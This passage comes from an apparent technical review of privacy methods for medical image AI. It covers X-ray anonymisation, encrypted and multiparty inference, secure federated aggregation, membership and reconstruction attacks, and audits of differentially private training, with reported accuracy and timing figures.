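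### Disguising a chest X-ray

The ribs, lungs and heart that identify the patient in a chest X-ray are also what the doctor needs to see, so they can't be cut out. *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (2022) introduced PriCheXy-Net, which slightly warps the whole image instead. One neural network calculates how far to move each part of the image. During training, a second network attempts to match the warped X-ray to its patient, and a third checks it for signs of disease. The first network learns to warp the image so that the second fails to match it but the third can still detect disease.

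Before PriCheXy-Net warped the images, the matching network had an AUROC of 81.8%. This fell to 74.7% with the weakest warping, 64.3% with a stronger setting and 57.7% with the strongest. An older method, Privacy-Net, reduced matching to 49.8%, but the disease classifier scored only 57.5%, so the images had lost most of their diagnostic value. DP-Pix reduced matching to between 50.0% and 52.5%. Of the methods tested, PriCheXy-Net came closest to hiding the patient's identity while keeping the signs of disease.

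The privacy test was fairly easy to pass, though. Packhäuser and colleagues' matching network had reached 99.4% on unaltered X-rays from the same collection, so a stronger attacker might do better than 57.7% on the warped ones. *LAPIS* (2026) presents a newer method, and its privacy test includes an attacker who retrains on the altered images.

Warping could also alter the shapes that doctors measure, such as the width of the heart. *LAPIS* therefore adds clinical constraints to keep the X-ray medically correct. Other researchers generate entirely new X-rays or optimise each image separately, but separate optimisation takes too much computing for a large collection and has to start again with every new image.

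### Removing text from the picture

Some scans have a name or birth date written into the picture itself, so deleting the patient details stored alongside it doesn't remove them. Packhäuser and colleagues recount that in 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before it was due because the images still contained personal information. Software can find text and cover it, but the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) says people still need to check the results. Some files are pictures of documents rather than patients, and objects in the scan can also carry identifying details.

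In 2024, the MIDI-B challenge tested software that removes identifying information from medical images, and ten teams completed it. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (Jiang, Xie and Wan, 2025) reports that the runner-up correctly carried out 99.92% of the required actions. Another team estimated its overall score at 99.81% in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), but still calls text inside images its most pressing unsolved problem.

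These scores are weak evidence of how well software handles text inside images, because the test set contained very few examples. The organisers' report, *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), shows one image in which the date of birth is still readable and another in which the software has covered part of the patient's anatomy. It also describes a case where the software removed the surname but left the first name. A black box over a lung could hide a tumour, though one in an empty corner should not affect a diagnosis. The challenge scored whether software removed the right information and kept the rest, but didn't test whether a diagnostic model became less accurate.

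## Experiments that analyse encrypted images

Encryption hides an image from the computer that analyses it but, unlike pixelation and defacing, removes no information, so the results should barely change. In most recent experiments, running a given network under encryption lowered its accuracy by about 2 points or less. But encrypted analysis is far slower, and researchers often choose a small or simplified network to make it feasible, which can lower accuracy much more.

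### Calculating without the key

With homomorphic encryption (HE), a hospital encrypts a scan and keeps the key. A cloud company runs its model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt.

This works because the encryption preserves addition and multiplication. If E(a) and E(b) are two encrypted numbers, the company can combine them so that

$$\text{Decrypt}\big(E(a)\oplus E(b)\big)=a+b,\qquad \text{Decrypt}\big(E(a)\otimes E(b)\big)=a\cdot b,$$

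where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations on the encrypted versions. The company never learns a, b or the result. A neural network mostly multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the products, so these two operations cover most of the work.

Microsoft researchers first showed this in 2016 with CryptoNets, a small network that read encrypted handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that CryptoNets took about 250 seconds to return an answer but could handle about 59,000 images an hour. Those figures imply that it processed about 4,100 images at once.

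Most newer systems use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted message, called a ciphertext, and calculates on all of them together. It handles decimals approximately, multiplying them by a scale and storing them as whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.731 becomes 731 and 0.5 becomes 500. Their product is 365,500, which has a scale of 1,000,000. The software divides by 1,000 and rounds to 366, so the result stands for 0.366 instead of 0.3655. Real systems use scales of many trillions, so each rounding error is tiny, but many accumulate in a deep network. The encryption also adds a little random noise.

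Each of those divisions uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity, so the server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Bootstrapping restores the capacity by producing a fresh ciphertext that holds almost the same number. To do this, the server carries out the decryption calculation on the ciphertext using an encrypted copy of the key, so the number stays hidden. Bootstrapping is slow, taking 73% and 82% of the total running time in two earlier systems, according to *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

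### Replacing steps that encryption can't do

Networks also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. The most common is ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. A server can't easily tell whether an encrypted number is negative, so developers replace ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. A simple one that fits ReLU reasonably well between −1 and 1 is

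$$\text{ReLU}(x)\approx 0.094+0.5x+0.469x^2 .$$

| x | ReLU | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 9.3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 14.3 |

Between −1 and 1, the polynomial differs from ReLU by less than 0.1, but at −5 it returns a large positive number where ReLU would return zero. Developers therefore have to keep the values inside the network within the chosen range, because a single value outside that range can corrupt every later calculation that uses it.

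A polynomial with higher powers of x follows ReLU more closely but uses more multiplications in a row, so the server has to bootstrap more often. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a polynomial with powers up to 59, which follows ReLU for inputs between −1 and 1. Each use takes seven levels of a ciphertext's capacity, and each level allows roughly one multiplication. The paper's 20-layer network bootstraps 19 times for every image.

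Li and colleagues chose a much cruder substitute with only two levels. They then trained the simplified network to imitate the original, a method called knowledge distillation, and kept 95–99% of the original accuracy across several tasks. A model that was 90% accurate would therefore lose 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

How well polynomials work also depends on the task and the network. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) describes software that chooses the polynomials automatically. Accuracy stayed high on CIFAR-10 and on a set of MRI scans, whatever the degree of the polynomials. On CIFAR-100, convolutional networks lost noticeably more accuracy, and the deeper ones were less accurate than transformers, a newer type of network. But the transformer needed higher-degree polynomials than a small convolutional network, which made it slower to run under encryption.

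### Seconds, minutes and batches

Ke and colleagues' encrypted ResNet-20 reached 92.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.41% without encryption. On a test set of 10,000 images, this difference would be 20 more mistakes. The largest error in any decrypted output was about 0.012, so encryption should change the answer only when two classes have nearly equal scores.

The running time changed far more. One image took 810.70 seconds on a single CPU core and 9.87 seconds on an Ascend 910B4, an AI chip. Classifying 10,000 images one after another would take about 94 days on the CPU core or 27 hours on the AI chip. Ordinary servers have dozens of cores, so the comparison with a single core overstates the AI chip's advantage. An earlier system by Rovida and colleagues took about five minutes per image on a laptop.

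Processing many images together is another way to speed up the work. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) packed the same colour channel of 32 CIFAR images into one ciphertext. As the network shrinks the images, their software fills the freed space in the ciphertexts with data from other images, which allows batches of up to 512 images.

The table compares running times from three studies. Ke et al. and Njungle et al. encrypted the whole network, but Nguyen et al. encrypted only the last layer.

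| Study and network | Hardware | Images at once | Wait for an answer | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke, ResNet-20 | One CPU core | 1 | 810.70 s | 810.70 s |
| Ke, ResNet-20 | One AI accelerator | 1 | 9.87 s | 9.87 s |
| Njungle, ResNet-20 | 32 CPU cores | 16 | 442 s | 27.6 s |
| Njungle, ResNet-20 | 32 CPU cores | 512 | 4,540 s | 8.9 s |
| Njungle, ResNet-34 | 32 CPU cores | 256 | 7,204 s | 28.1 s |
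| Nguyen, last layer of a transformer | 24-core CPU and a local device | 1 | 0.18 s | 0.18 s |

With full batches, the 32-core server processes ResNet-20 images slightly faster than the accelerator. But each result arrives only when the whole batch is finished, after about 76 minutes. That may suit a hospital that analyses stored scans overnight, but not one that needs a result while the patient waits. A full batch also needs 99 GB of memory.

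Njungle and colleagues also list a "total batch processing time" of 14,531 seconds for the 512 images, more than three times the wait in the table. Elsewhere they seem to describe this figure as bootstrapping time, so it may be the combined time of many processors running in parallel. If it were the elapsed time, each image would have taken 28 seconds.

Their accuracy losses were somewhat larger than in the experiment by Ke and colleagues. ResNet-20 fell from 92.8% to 92.2% on CIFAR-10, and the deeper ResNet-34 fell from 76.5% to 74.4% on CIFAR-100. They tested only 1,024 images from each collection, so the losses amount to about six extra mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. A larger test could give noticeably different figures.

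All of these photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, except those Nguyen and colleagues used for the transformer. A chest X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 has 100 times as many pixels, so these times are a poor guide to the speed of encrypted diagnosis. A closer comparison is NeuJeans, an earlier system that Nguyen and colleagues cite, which ran whole networks on encrypted ImageNet pictures. It took 14 seconds per image with a version of ResNet-18 and 56 seconds with ResNet-50.

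### Encrypting only part of the work

Nguyen and colleagues' system was equally accurate with and without encryption on all five collections they tested, including CIFAR-100 (92.69%) and ImageNet (85.99%). However, only the last layer of the network ran on encrypted data. A trusted device, such as a server inside the hospital, runs the earlier layers on the original, unencrypted image. It then encrypts the resulting list of 512 or 768 numbers and sends it to the cloud, which calculates the last layer. This layer contains no ReLU, so it needs no polynomial or bootstrapping, and the errors were far too small to change any answer.

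The design protects the image from the cloud, provided the local device is trustworthy, but it leaves the cloud little to compute. For ImageNet, the last layer requires 768,000 multiplications, while the layers before it require billions. The local device could therefore compute the last layer itself almost instantly. Using the cloud makes sense mainly if someone else owns the last layer and wants to keep it secret, or if the cloud holds data that the device lacks, as in Apple's photo search. The result doesn't show that encrypting a whole network of this size would preserve accuracy.

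*Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) uses a similar design for tissue images. The hospital's transformer turns each image into 768 numbers, and the server classifies them in encrypted form with 90.02% accuracy, somewhat below the accuracy without encryption. Each image took 66 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 without encryption. Li and colleagues also run the first layers of their ResNet-20 on the user's device, which is one reason they needed only 16.9 seconds per image. Those layers can run there because they come from a public model and contain nothing secret.

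Another option is to encrypt only the sensitive part of the picture. Backour, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypt What Matters*, encrypted a 32 by 32 pixel region of 224 by 224 pixel images, about 2% of the area. The server does any calculation that doesn't depend on this region without encryption, and the final answer is exactly the same as with full encryption. They used TFHE, a different scheme that looks up each ReLU result in an encrypted table, so they didn't need polynomials. However, they had to round the network's weights and internal values to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 values.

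Encrypting only the region made the VGG-11 network 18 times faster, cutting the time on a laptop from 75 minutes to about four. ResNet-18 became 5.1 times faster and AlexNet 4.3 times. These networks had only 1/16 to 1/64 of the usual number of channels, so full-size versions would take much longer. The speedup depends on how early a network combines distant parts of the image. Backour and colleagues predict no speedup for a standard vision transformer, because every part of the image affects every other part almost from the start.

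The server can see the encrypted region's position and everything outside it. That might be acceptable if the region contains a name printed in the corner of a scan. Encrypting only part of the image would not hide where a street photograph was taken, however, and a box around one spot on a lung could reveal that a doctor suspects a tumour there.

### Accuracy lost before encryption

Most studies compare a network running on encrypted images with the same network running on unencrypted ones. This is the right way to measure the effect of encryption, but a developer who didn't need encryption would often choose a more accurate network. The table shows the accuracy gap for both comparisons. For CIFAR-10, the first column of scores uses the figure for ordinary deep networks from the private-training experiments. For CIFAR-100, it uses the transformer that Nguyen and colleagues ran on unencrypted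 images.

| Study | Images | More accurate network, unencrypted | Chosen network, unencrypted | Chosen network, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | CIFAR-10 | Over 95% | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| Ke | CIFAR-10 | Over 95% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Njungle | CIFAR-10 | Over 95% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Njungle | CIFAR-100 | 92.7% | 76.5% | 74.4% |

The first row comes from *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (Shah, Virani and Srivastava, 2026), which tested a network with one convolutional layer and replaced ReLU with squaring, which takes a single multiplication. Encryption appears to have lowered the network's accuracy by 2 points, but choosing such a simple network had already lowered it by about 39. The 2-point difference is uncertain because the encrypted and unencrypted scores probably come from different sets of images. The encrypted score comes from 1,000 images, but an unencrypted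 score of exactly 56.12% on 1,000 images would require 561.2 correct answers.

Choosing ResNet-20 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 2 points, several times as much as encryption does. On CIFAR-100 the gap is about 16 points, although some of that comes from the transformer's pretraining rather than its design. The gap is similar on ImageNet, where NeuJeans scored 74.1% with ResNet-50 on 3,000 encrypted images, about 12 points below the transformer's score on the full set of 50,000 unencrypted images.

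Any accuracy lost by replacing ReLU with polynomials is easy to miss if developers train the network with polynomials from the start, as Shah and colleagues did, because the unencrypted score already includes that loss. To see the full effect of choosing encryption, a hospital would need to compare the encrypted system with the best model it could otherwise run. Faster hardware should narrow the gap between the two by making larger encrypted networks practical.

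### Splitting numbers between computers

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can avoid much of this loss because it can run an ordinary network, including its ReLU steps. It splits every number into pieces that are meaningless on their own and gives them to several computers, rather than having one computer work on encrypted numbers. In one common method, additive secret sharing, the pieces are random numbers that add up to the real one, with sums wrapping around at a fixed limit as a clock does at 12.

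Suppose two hospitals want to use three computers to add the numbers 12 and 30 without revealing them, in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Each hospital splits its number into three pieces, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its number.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's number | 71 | 58 | 83 | 12 |
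| Hospital B's number | 45 | 9 | 76 | 30 |
| Sum | 16 | 67 | 59 | 42 |

Each computer adds its own two pieces, and the three results together give 42. No single computer learns anything about 12 or 30, but all three could recover both by pooling their pieces.

Addition needs no messages between the computers until the end. Multiplication does. If one computer holds a₁ and b₁ and another holds a₂ and b₂, then

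$$(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)=a_1b_1+a_1b_2+a_2b_1+a_2b_2 ,$$

and the two middle terms combine numbers held by different computers. The computers have to exchange disguised values to calculate them. ReLU takes even more messages, because the computers have to work out jointly whether a hidden number is negative. The result should be nearly the same as without MPC, apart from rounding, but a deep network requires an enormous amount of communication.

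Researchers have used MPC for several kinds of medical image. *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (2020) introduced PriMIA, free software that Kaissis and colleagues tested on children's chest X-rays. Their model classifies each X-ray as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, and a hospital can use it without revealing the X-ray or seeing the model. In *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow* (2020), Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues ran a larger network on chest X-rays and another that outlines regions in 3D CT scans for radiotherapy. Their improved method uses three computers.

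Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, measured both accuracy and computing requirements. They ran a 121-layer network on 1,149 chest X-rays from seven sites in the United States and India, using MPC between one computer for the hospital and one for the model's owner. Average AUROC was 89% on one test set and 90% on the other, both with and without MPC. The largest difference for any diagnosis was for enlarged hearts in one set, where AUROC was 88% without MPC and 90% with it. MPC cannot improve a model, so this was probably due to chance or a small difference in how the two versions ran.

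Analysing each X-ray took 15 minutes with MPC, compared with 0.3 seconds without it, and the two computers exchanged 60 GB for each 0.3 MB image. Processing all 1,149 images one at a time would take 12 days and generate 69 TB of traffic. Using more computers would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the traffic. These timings date from 2021, so current systems may be faster.

Soin and colleagues argue that analysing encrypted images can save time despite this delay, because the legal agreements for sharing images can take weeks or months. They wanted to let a hospital test a company's model before buying it. Their argument is reasonable for a one-off test on about a thousand images, but much weaker for daily diagnosis, where the hospital would pay for the computing and traffic with every scan.

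### Hiding each hospital's update

Encryption adds much less work when it covers only one step of federated learning. Secure aggregation hides only the model updates, while training runs on unencrypted data. Combining the hidden updates takes only additions and multiplication by fixed numbers, so it requires no polynomial fitting and no lengthy exchanges for every layer.

In *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis*, Truhn, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on two cancer tasks, using a method based on secret sharing. One model outlined brain tumours in MRI scans, with the training scans divided among five simulated hospitals. The other used tissue slides from patients with bowel cancer to predict a genetic feature that helps doctors choose a treatment.

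| Task and test set | Models trained at one site | Federated, unencrypted | Federated, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (Dice score) | 0.66–0.78 | 0.817 | 0.803 |
| Bowel cancer, clinical trial (AUROC) | 70.4–74.7% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Bowel cancer, Yorkshire patients (AUROC) | 77.1–82.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% |

The encrypted version did slightly worse on brain tumours and slightly better on both bowel cancer tests. None of these differences was statistically significant, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain them. Combining the sites' data improved the scores far more than encryption could have lowered them.

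Encrypting and combining the updates took less than 1% of the computing time for brain tumours and less than 5% for bowel cancer. The bowel cancer figure was higher because that network was small and quick to train. Truhn and colleagues ran everything inside one institution and assumed constant network delays, so hospitals connected over the internet might wait longer.

An attack on the unencrypted updates recovered recognisable brain scans after 120 steps. With encrypted updates, 40,000 steps revealed nothing identifiable. The participating hospitals must trust one another for this protection to work, because they all use the same key. If one of them gave the key to the server's operator, the operator could read everyone's updates.

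Neither encryption nor MPC stops the finished model's answers from revealing information about its training images. Truhn and colleagues say that differential privacy would be mandatory if the hospitals shared their model with anyone they didn't trust. They left it out because the hospitals trusted one another and didn't plan to publish the model. A group that later decided to sell its model would have to train it again with noise and accept any loss of accuracy that caused.

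## Attack tests of how much privacy noisy training provides

The privacy budget ε limits what any attacker could learn from a model, but real attackers may learn far less. Researchers therefore attack their own models to measure how much protection they get for a given loss of accuracy. These tests suggest that even a little noise can stop some attacks while barely reducing accuracy. However, a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, and the ε that researchers report is sometimes wrong.

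### Scoring a membership attack

The strongest membership inference attacks compare the target model with models the attacker has trained. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the target image and some without it, and records a score for how well each one fits the image. The scores of the two groups form two bell curves. The attacker then computes which curve better matches the target model's score s:

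$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)} .$$

A high ratio suggests that the image was in the training set. Fitting separate curves for each image helps because models classify some images easily whether or not those images were in the training set.

The share of correct guesses is a poor measure of such an attack. An attacker who is certain about one record in 100 and guesses on the rest is right only 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless. Many researchers now report how many members the attack finds while mislabeling only 0.1% of non-members as members.

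Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that even this score can miss serious leaks, because it is still an average over the dataset. They imagine a program that reveals whether one person was in the training set and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, it would look almost perfectly private. They recommend scoring the attack on the most vulnerable records instead. Testers can approximate these with canaries, which are unusual records planted in the training set, such as a picture of a cat labelled "truck". A model can usually get a canary's label right only by memorising it.

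They applied this test to five defences that offer no mathematical guarantee but had seemed to protect privacy with little loss of accuracy. All five kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88% or more, but leaked about ten times as much as the usual evaluation suggested. Some of the original tests had used attacks that were outdated or not adapted to the defence.

HAMP, one of the defences they broke, disguises how confident the model is but leaves its chosen label unchanged. The successful attack ignores confidence and checks how often the model correctly labels 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on mislabelled canaries and found 28.5% of the members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

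### Three medical datasets and three attackers

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the image itself. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, a preprint of a study published in 2024, measured this risk alongside accuracy. They trained models without pretraining on three collections:

- RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes.
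- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted by whether they needed immediate treatment.
- MSD Liver has 131 CT scans, in which the model outlined the liver and any tumours.

The researchers considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only needs to match it to the model. The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened. For these two, they calculated a mathematical upper limit on the share of images at risk.

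They tested the third, "realistic" attacker by experiment. This attacker runs the server in a federated learning project, controls the network's design and training settings, and knows the size of the images but not their content. The server puts an extra layer at the front of the network that connects to every pixel, then tells the hospital to train on one image at a time. For a unit in that layer with weights w and bias b, the gradient for the weights is the image x multiplied by the gradient for the bias. The server can therefore recover the image by division:

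$$x=\frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b},$$

where L is the model's error. DP-SGD adds noise to both gradients, which spoils the result. An image counted as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients for the first two collections and Dice scores for the third, all as percentages of a perfect score. Each value is an average over five training runs.

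| Images | ε | Score | Limit, worst-case attacker | Limit, relaxed attacker | Recovered by realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 64.95% | Under 0.05% | Under 0.05% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.75% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 69.99% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.83% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No DP | 71.83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
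| Skin lesions | 1 | 15.60% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 37.48% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 20 | 42.83% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 10⁹ | 51.98% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | No DP | 51.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver / tumour | 1 | 42.84% / 0.96% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| Liver / tumour | 8 | 74.71% / 3.01% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Liver / tumour | 20 | 79.06% / 5.55% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
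| Liver / tumour | 10⁹ | 91.20% / 29.73% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver / tumour | No DP | 91.58% / 28.38% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 8, the score fell by 3.1 points on RadImageNet, 14.2 on skin lesions and 25.4 on tumours. The drop was larger for smaller collections, as the signal-to-noise calculation predicts, although the tasks also differ in difficulty. The tumour model was weak even without DP and useless at any ε of 20 or less.

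The liver result is much worse than that of the 2021 experiment by Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, where the Dice score barely fell at ε = 0.12. The later model was trained on 131 three-dimensional scans without pretraining, which may explain much of the difference.

At an ε of a billion or more, almost all of the loss disappeared. The remaining differences on skin lesions, livers and tumours were not statistically significant, though a small difference could easily go undetected in only five runs. On RadImageNet, a significant loss of 1 point remained. Part of that loss may come from the network design, which differed between the private and ordinary models.

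The limit also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. For skin lesions at ε = 20, it falls from 22.30% to 0.78% if the attacker doesn't already have the image.

### Whether a budget of a billion protects anyone

Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train a model on sensitive data without any DP, since very weak DP stopped reconstruction and barely reduced accuracy. They argue that an attacker who already holds a patient's scan gains little from learning that it was in the training set, and that patients would worry more about someone reconstructing their scans.

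An ε of a billion guarantees nothing, since the formal limits in the table are 100% at that budget, the same as without DP. The noise multiplier in the skin-lesion attack was 0.02, far below the level at which Ertan and van Dijk proved that a fully informed attacker must gain a substantial advantage.

An attacker who learns that a patient's scan was in the training set can also learn more than the scan alone shows. For example, Knolle and colleagues describe a training set containing only cancer patients, where membership would reveal the diagnosis. Ziller and colleagues did not test membership attacks at these privacy budgets.

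One failed attack also doesn't rule out a better one. The division formula doesn't account for noise. An attacker who expected noise might combine several updates, or clean up the result using a model of what CT scans normally look like. Software has already restored some blurred pictures in this way. Even the existing attack recovered 39% of the liver images almost perfectly once the noise was small enough, at ε = 10¹⁵.

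The 100% recovery rate without DP also depends on the dishonest server training on one image at a time. With the real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images, even without noise. A hospital that checked the network and batch size before training could therefore block much of this attack without DP.

Before this experiment, *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) summarised work by Jayaraman and Evans as finding that settings with little loss of accuracy gave little effective privacy, while settings with strong privacy made models useless. Ziller and colleagues challenge the first claim. Later training methods have weakened the second, at least for large or pretrained models.

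They get some support from Aerni and colleagues, who also trained a version of DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. It reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 82% for the best from-scratch models at ε = 8, and it leaked less than all five of the other defences. Weak noise can therefore reduce membership leakage too, but the comparison was only with other methods that lack useful guarantees.

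Ziller and colleagues warn that their results don't justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit. Their narrower advice, that weak DP is better than none, is sound. Weak DP reduces accuracy very little, although it slows down training. A hospital still shouldn't tell patients that a model trained this way is private.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

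An audit uses an attack to test the privacy budget itself. Since DP limits an attacker's error rates, an attack that does better than the limit allows proves that ε must be larger. If α is the false alarm rate and β the share of members the attack misses, then

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The same formula holds with α and β swapped, and the auditor uses whichever gives the larger value.

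Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with a canary and 200 without it. The attack misses the canary in 20 of the first group and raises 10 false alarms in the second, so β is 10% and α is 5%. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Because these rates are estimated from a limited number of models, a careful auditor uses the highest error rates within their confidence intervals. At the usual 95% level, this lowers the bound on ε to about 2.2.

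The number of models also limits how large an ε the audit can detect. With 200 models of each kind, even an attack that never made a mistake would prove only that ε is at least about 4. A low result can therefore mean that the model is private, that the attack was weak or that the auditor trained too few models.

Modi and colleagues report that earlier audits of DP-SGD measured privacy loss within about 30% of its proven budget. In some, the attacker could choose the gradient of the canary (the example planted to test for leakage), which is rarely possible in practice. Others got similar results with access only to the finished model, in one case by planting an ordinary image. The mathematical guarantee therefore doesn't always greatly overstate the privacy loss.

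In their own audits, they planted images, called canaries, in the training set and attacked only the finished model. At a proven ε of 10, the attacks gave a lower bound on ε of about 3.7 for a model that reads handwritten digits and between 0.5 and 2.9 on CIFAR-10, depending on the canary. The gap between 2.9 and 10 could mean that an attacker who sees only the finished model learns less than the guarantee allows, or that the attacks were too weak.

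### Removing the images most at risk

Modi and colleagues then tried to lower the audited value without adding noise. After each pass through the data, their software permanently drops the five images in each class that would change the model most. Over 100 passes, this removes 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and 8.3% of the digit images.

An ordinary outlier filter could weaken the privacy guarantee, because one person's image might affect which other images the filter removes. This filter scores each image using only that image and the current private model. If two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one after the filter drops the same number of top-scoring images from each. The proven ε therefore stays the same.

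The table shows the results at a proven ε of 10 for three kinds of canary. The "altered" images have small changes meant to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. The "rare direction" canaries differ from the other images in the way those images vary least.

| Images and canary | Audited ε, standard | Audited ε, filtered | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.75% | 70.14% |
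| CIFAR-10, mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 71.37% | 70.61% |
| CIFAR-10, rare direction | 2.93 | 0 | 71.02% | 70.86% |
| Digits, altered | 3.03 | 0 | 98.57% | 97.78% |
| Digits, mislabelled | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.64% | 97.89% |
| Digits, rare direction | 3.46 | 0 | 98.60% | 97.89% |

Filtering lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in every row, but errors on the digits rose by about half, from roughly 140 to 210 per 10,000 images.

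A model with an audited ε of 0 may still leak information. Modi and colleagues say that their measure covers only the attacks they tried and is not a formal guarantee. They failed to design an image that could get past the filter and still be detected by an attack, but they broke the defence with a stronger attacker who could choose gradients directly. The attacker planted two groups of canaries whose effects cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the audited ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26.

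Their estimates also rely on two common statistical shortcuts. They chose the best attack threshold and measured its success on the same models, and they assumed that the attacker's error rates follow a particular curve. Without these shortcuts, the strictest estimates for standard DP-SGD on the digits fell below 0.7, and many others fell to zero. The filter still looked better or no worse in most of these comparisons, but it had much less leakage to remove.

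The filter can also discard images from small groups. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every image from the minority groups when they made up 0.5% of their class. When they made up 25%, it removed 3–4% of their images, compared with about 1% of the majority's. This is a serious drawback for medical images, because the scans that change a model most may come from patients with unusual anatomy or rare diseases. If Feldman is right that models need to memorise rare examples, dropping these scans could reduce accuracy for similar patients without much effect on average accuracy.

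### When the reported ε is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the software trains the model the way the privacy calculation assumes. Most calculations assume that each image has an independent chance of entering each batch. An image may then appear several times in one pass through the data or not at all, and this uncertainty helps hide it. Many programs instead shuffle the images and split them into equal batches. This is faster, but every image then appears exactly once per pass.

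Developers who shuffle the images often still report the ε for independent sampling. Modi and colleagues call this a heuristic because the proof doesn't cover shuffling. The papers they cite for the practice include the influential one by De and colleagues. When they audited digit models trained both ways, most of their estimates were no higher with shuffling, but the audits were too imprecise to show that the reported ε is right.

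Another mismatch is in the last step of DP-SGD, which divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size B. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance reveals nothing, but *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that programs often calculate the divisor from the number of training images, N. Adding one person then changes the divisor and makes the noise slightly smaller, which the standard privacy calculation leaves out.

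Each parameter provides only a tiny clue, but a large network has millions of parameters. With 60,000 images, adding one person shrinks the noise by about one part in 60,000. An attacker who knows everyone else's gradients and sees the noise on 1.5 million parameters can estimate the size of the noise to within about one part in 1,700. This is too imprecise for one update to be of much use, but a rough calculation suggests that 200 updates would let the attacker guess correctly whether the person was included about 58% of the time from the noise size alone.

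The problem can be worse in recent versions of Opacus, Meta's free software for DP-SGD, which by default round the expected batch size down to a whole number. With 140,199 images and a sampling rate of 0.5%, for example, adding one image raises the rounded batch size from 700 to 701. By the same rough calculation, the attacker could then guess correctly almost 90% of the time after a single update. At that sampling rate, adding an image changes the rounded batch size for only one dataset size in 200.

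Wang and colleagues audited the training steps of four published methods and found more leakage than claimed in all of them. They used datasets of four or five images and a single update, because larger audits would have taken too much computing. Their evidence for realistic datasets is theoretical. On a small dataset, an earlier audit of Opacus found an ε of at least 2.5 where the software reported 1.2, but it found no such gap on large datasets. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a divisor that doesn't depend on the exact number of images.

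### What this does to published trade-off curves

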